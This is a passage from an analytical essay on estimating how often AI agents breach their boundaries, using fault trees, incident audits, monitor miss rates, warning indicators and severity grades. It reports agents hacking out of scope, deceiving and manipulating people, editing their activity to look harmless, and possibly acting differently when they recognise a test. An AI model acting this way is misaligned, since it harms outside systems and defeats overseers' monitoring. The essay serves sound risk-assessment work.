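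These rates come from a test and don't measure how often agents would behave this way in deployment. To measure what the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The task called for hacking, nobody had told the agents not to involve outsiders, and a configuration error made the task appear unsolvable within its scope to some agents. AISI adds that a few agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task, so the error is only part of the explanation.

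Conditions like these can change the result greatly. In an experiment that Bouke cites, the rate of harmful out-of-scope effects ranged from 0 to 55 per cent across four combinations of weakened instructions and opportunity. OpenAI reports that its production software and instructions can cut an agent's tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1 per cent of its level in the test settings. This finding is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in the result.

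If the company used 8.2 per cent for the attempt branch and left the other branches alone, the estimated frequency of severe damage would be about once in 300 years. If production safeguards reduced attempts a hundredfold, it would be about once in 30,000 years. Uncertainty about whether the test resembles deployment is therefore much larger than the statistical interval. The company could reduce this uncertainty by running its own agent, with its usual instructions and safeguards, on harmless copies of real tasks.

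### Evidence on the boundary, the monitor and the damage

To estimate the boundary branch, researchers have to record attempts and breaches in the same runs. Bouke cites two evaluations that did. In one, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent of all runs, or about half of the runs with an attempt. In the other, agents made attempts in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, or 13 per cent of the runs with an attempt (95 per cent interval, 3 to 34 per cent).

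These figures describe boundaries that researchers built for their tests, so the company has to test its own. It should repeat the test with each new agent, because a more capable agent may try things that the boundary is less able to block. It should also log blocked attempts, because a count of successful ones doesn't show how often agents tried. In one study, agents never succeeded in using tools without authorisation in 840 runs, but a test environment that blocks every attempt would guarantee that result whatever the agents tried.

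The Hugging Face case shows that the example company's tree needs a branch for whether staff act on the monitor's alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the agents but decided not to stop the test. The example company's tree assumes that an alert ends the breach. If its monitor detects 80 per cent of breaches but staff act on only three-quarters of the alerts, the chance that a breach continues is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.4 instead of 0.2, which doubles the frequency of severe damage.

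OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's riskier actions, on records from the incident. OpenAI reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the runs because it already knew something had gone wrong in them. To estimate the reviewer's miss rate, it would need a sample that included breaches it had not found through its existing monitors.

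There is still almost no data for the severe-damage branch. Even if none of the 20 incidents with an out-of-scope effect had been severe by the company's definition, the upper bound for zero failures in 20 trials would be 14 per cent, well above the example's 1 per cent. The incidents were also not a random sample of missed breaches, since somebody eventually discovered all of them.

These incidents can still serve as precursors. In the Hugging Face case, the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. An analyst using the company's tree would call this a missed breach, with a conditional severe-failure probability of 0.01. The AISI case is harder to score. The behaviour began on 25 July, and security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. If detection after three days counts as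 catching the breach, the score is 0.002; otherwise it is 0.01. The company should set a time limit for detection before it scores any events.

Even with that limit, the order would be uncertain, because the last branch covers different kinds of harm in the two cases and 0.01 is an invented figure for a different company. In the AISI case, the decisive safeguard was an outsider's judgement, which the tree does not include. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

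### Reporting delays, recognised tests and changing models

The public learns about an incident only if someone finds and discloses it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that recent cases came to light through independent research and disclosures by AI developers, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. A developer that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will therefore appear to have more dangerous agents than other developers.

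Delays also distort recent counts. According to Bouke's timeline, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, OpenAI detected this on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. If that delay were typical, an audit ending in late September would miss most events after mid-June, and an analyst might mistake the missing cases for an improvement. Grouping incidents by the date they happened and estimating how many reports are still to come would reduce the error, but the record contains too few detection dates to do this well.

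Agents that recognise a test could skew its results in either direction. AISI cannot be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real. In another set of incidents in Bouke's audit, Google's Gemini stopped all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real, so it may have been more willing to act when it believed the situation was fictional. An agent might instead behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it.

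Suppose an agent recognises half of its tests and makes an attempt in 6 per cent of them overall. It might make attempts in 2 per cent of the tests it recognises and 10 per cent of the others, in which case the rate in real use could be 10 per cent. The same result would also fit the reverse, in which case the rate in real use could be 2 per cent. Researchers can make tests more realistic or compare runs in which the agent appears suspicious with the rest, although an agent may not reveal whether it suspects a test.

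Models also change before enough cases accumulate to give a good estimate for any one version. If the company replaces its agent every four months, each version will receive about 67 impossible tasks, make about three attempts and breach the boundary 0.3 times on average.

As a compromise, the company could give old results less weight. It might count 100 attempts by the previous version as 20, with two breaches instead of ten. With the Jeffreys prior, this gives a boundary failure probability of 0.12, which new results can still change. The size of the discount is a judgement, but the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it should be large for the attempt branch. Audits of passwords and permissions measure the company's systems more than the agent, so they stay useful for longer.

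### Warning indicators

If counts arrive too slowly, a company might watch for warning signs instead. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to monitor threats. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and drift in a model's behaviour.

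The indicators are combined with warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers repeated ones. The criteria for level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures do not work.

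The levels are hard to apply because they mix an incident's setting with its frequency and severity. For example, the AISI incident happened in a controlled test, which fits level 1. But one agent tried to deceive and manipulate people, sought their help without permission, and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which fits two of the criteria for level 4.

A warning sign also has to be more common before a disaster than when no disaster follows. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments and in products. Suppose tests find deception in every model that later causes a disaster, and in 90 per cent of models that never do. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so observing deception barely changes the odds. The rate of deceptive actions per 1,000 runs under fixed conditions could be much more informative, because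 it can still rise or fall after the first case.

The list is more useful for checking the tree than for calculating a probability. Deception may raise the chance that the monitor misses a breach, and manipulation may open a path through an employee that avoids the boundary. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is a kind of out-of-scope attempt, so counting it separately would exaggerate the risk. Agreed levels could also help a company decide in advance when staff must stop an agent, a decision that OpenAI's staff had to make for themselves in June.

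### Severity grades

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, address the other half of a ranking, which is how bad an outcome would be. They grade loss of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
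- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Adding persistence is useful because a single end state can include both brief and lasting harm. In the AI agent example, a $5 million loss counts as limited damage whether it ends when someone disconnects the agent or continues for months. The second case may need a branch for whether the company can stop the loss.

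The grades are too broad to rank most failures. Bounded loss of control covers everything from an event that just qualifies as national to a disaster that falls short of permanent catastrophe. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios, and describes the resulting scheme as approximate. It placed the scenarios on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100 and used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the scores cannot show whether the two qualities differ.

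Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, although it is central to the catastrophe whose probability Carlsmith estimated. They give no probabilities for the scenarios they include. A company could use the grades to label its end states for a general audience, but to rank those states it would still need to express losses in money, lives or some other unit.

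### Reporting rules

Better branch estimates depend on reporting rules closer to those behind the reactor precursor programme, which could draw on compulsory, standardised reports. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

Australia has since proposed a stricter scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the government to the June breach until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. On 10 November 2026, the government announced that it would legislate to require rapid notification of incidents and create a regulator to enforce the requirement.

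Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review of the breach. One is to explore protections for people who report near misses. These could matter a great deal for the early branches, where near misses are the main evidence. But the government has not published draft legislation, a starting date or the thresholds for who must report. Its announcement also does not mention limits on how officials may use incident reports, and companies may disclose less if they fear that a report will be used as evidence against them.

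Bouke proposes that incident reports should state whether the agent could have completed the task within scope, whether it had a way to stop and used it, what kind of weakness let it through, how many agents took part and how they communicated, and when the event occurred, was detected and was disclosed. He also asks that evaluations report the retry limit and separately record blocked attempts, safe stops and cases where the agent ran out of tries.

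The list for incident reports should also include the number of comparable tasks the agents handled over the same period. Without that number, a regulator could not compare the breach rates of two developers that each report ten breaches.
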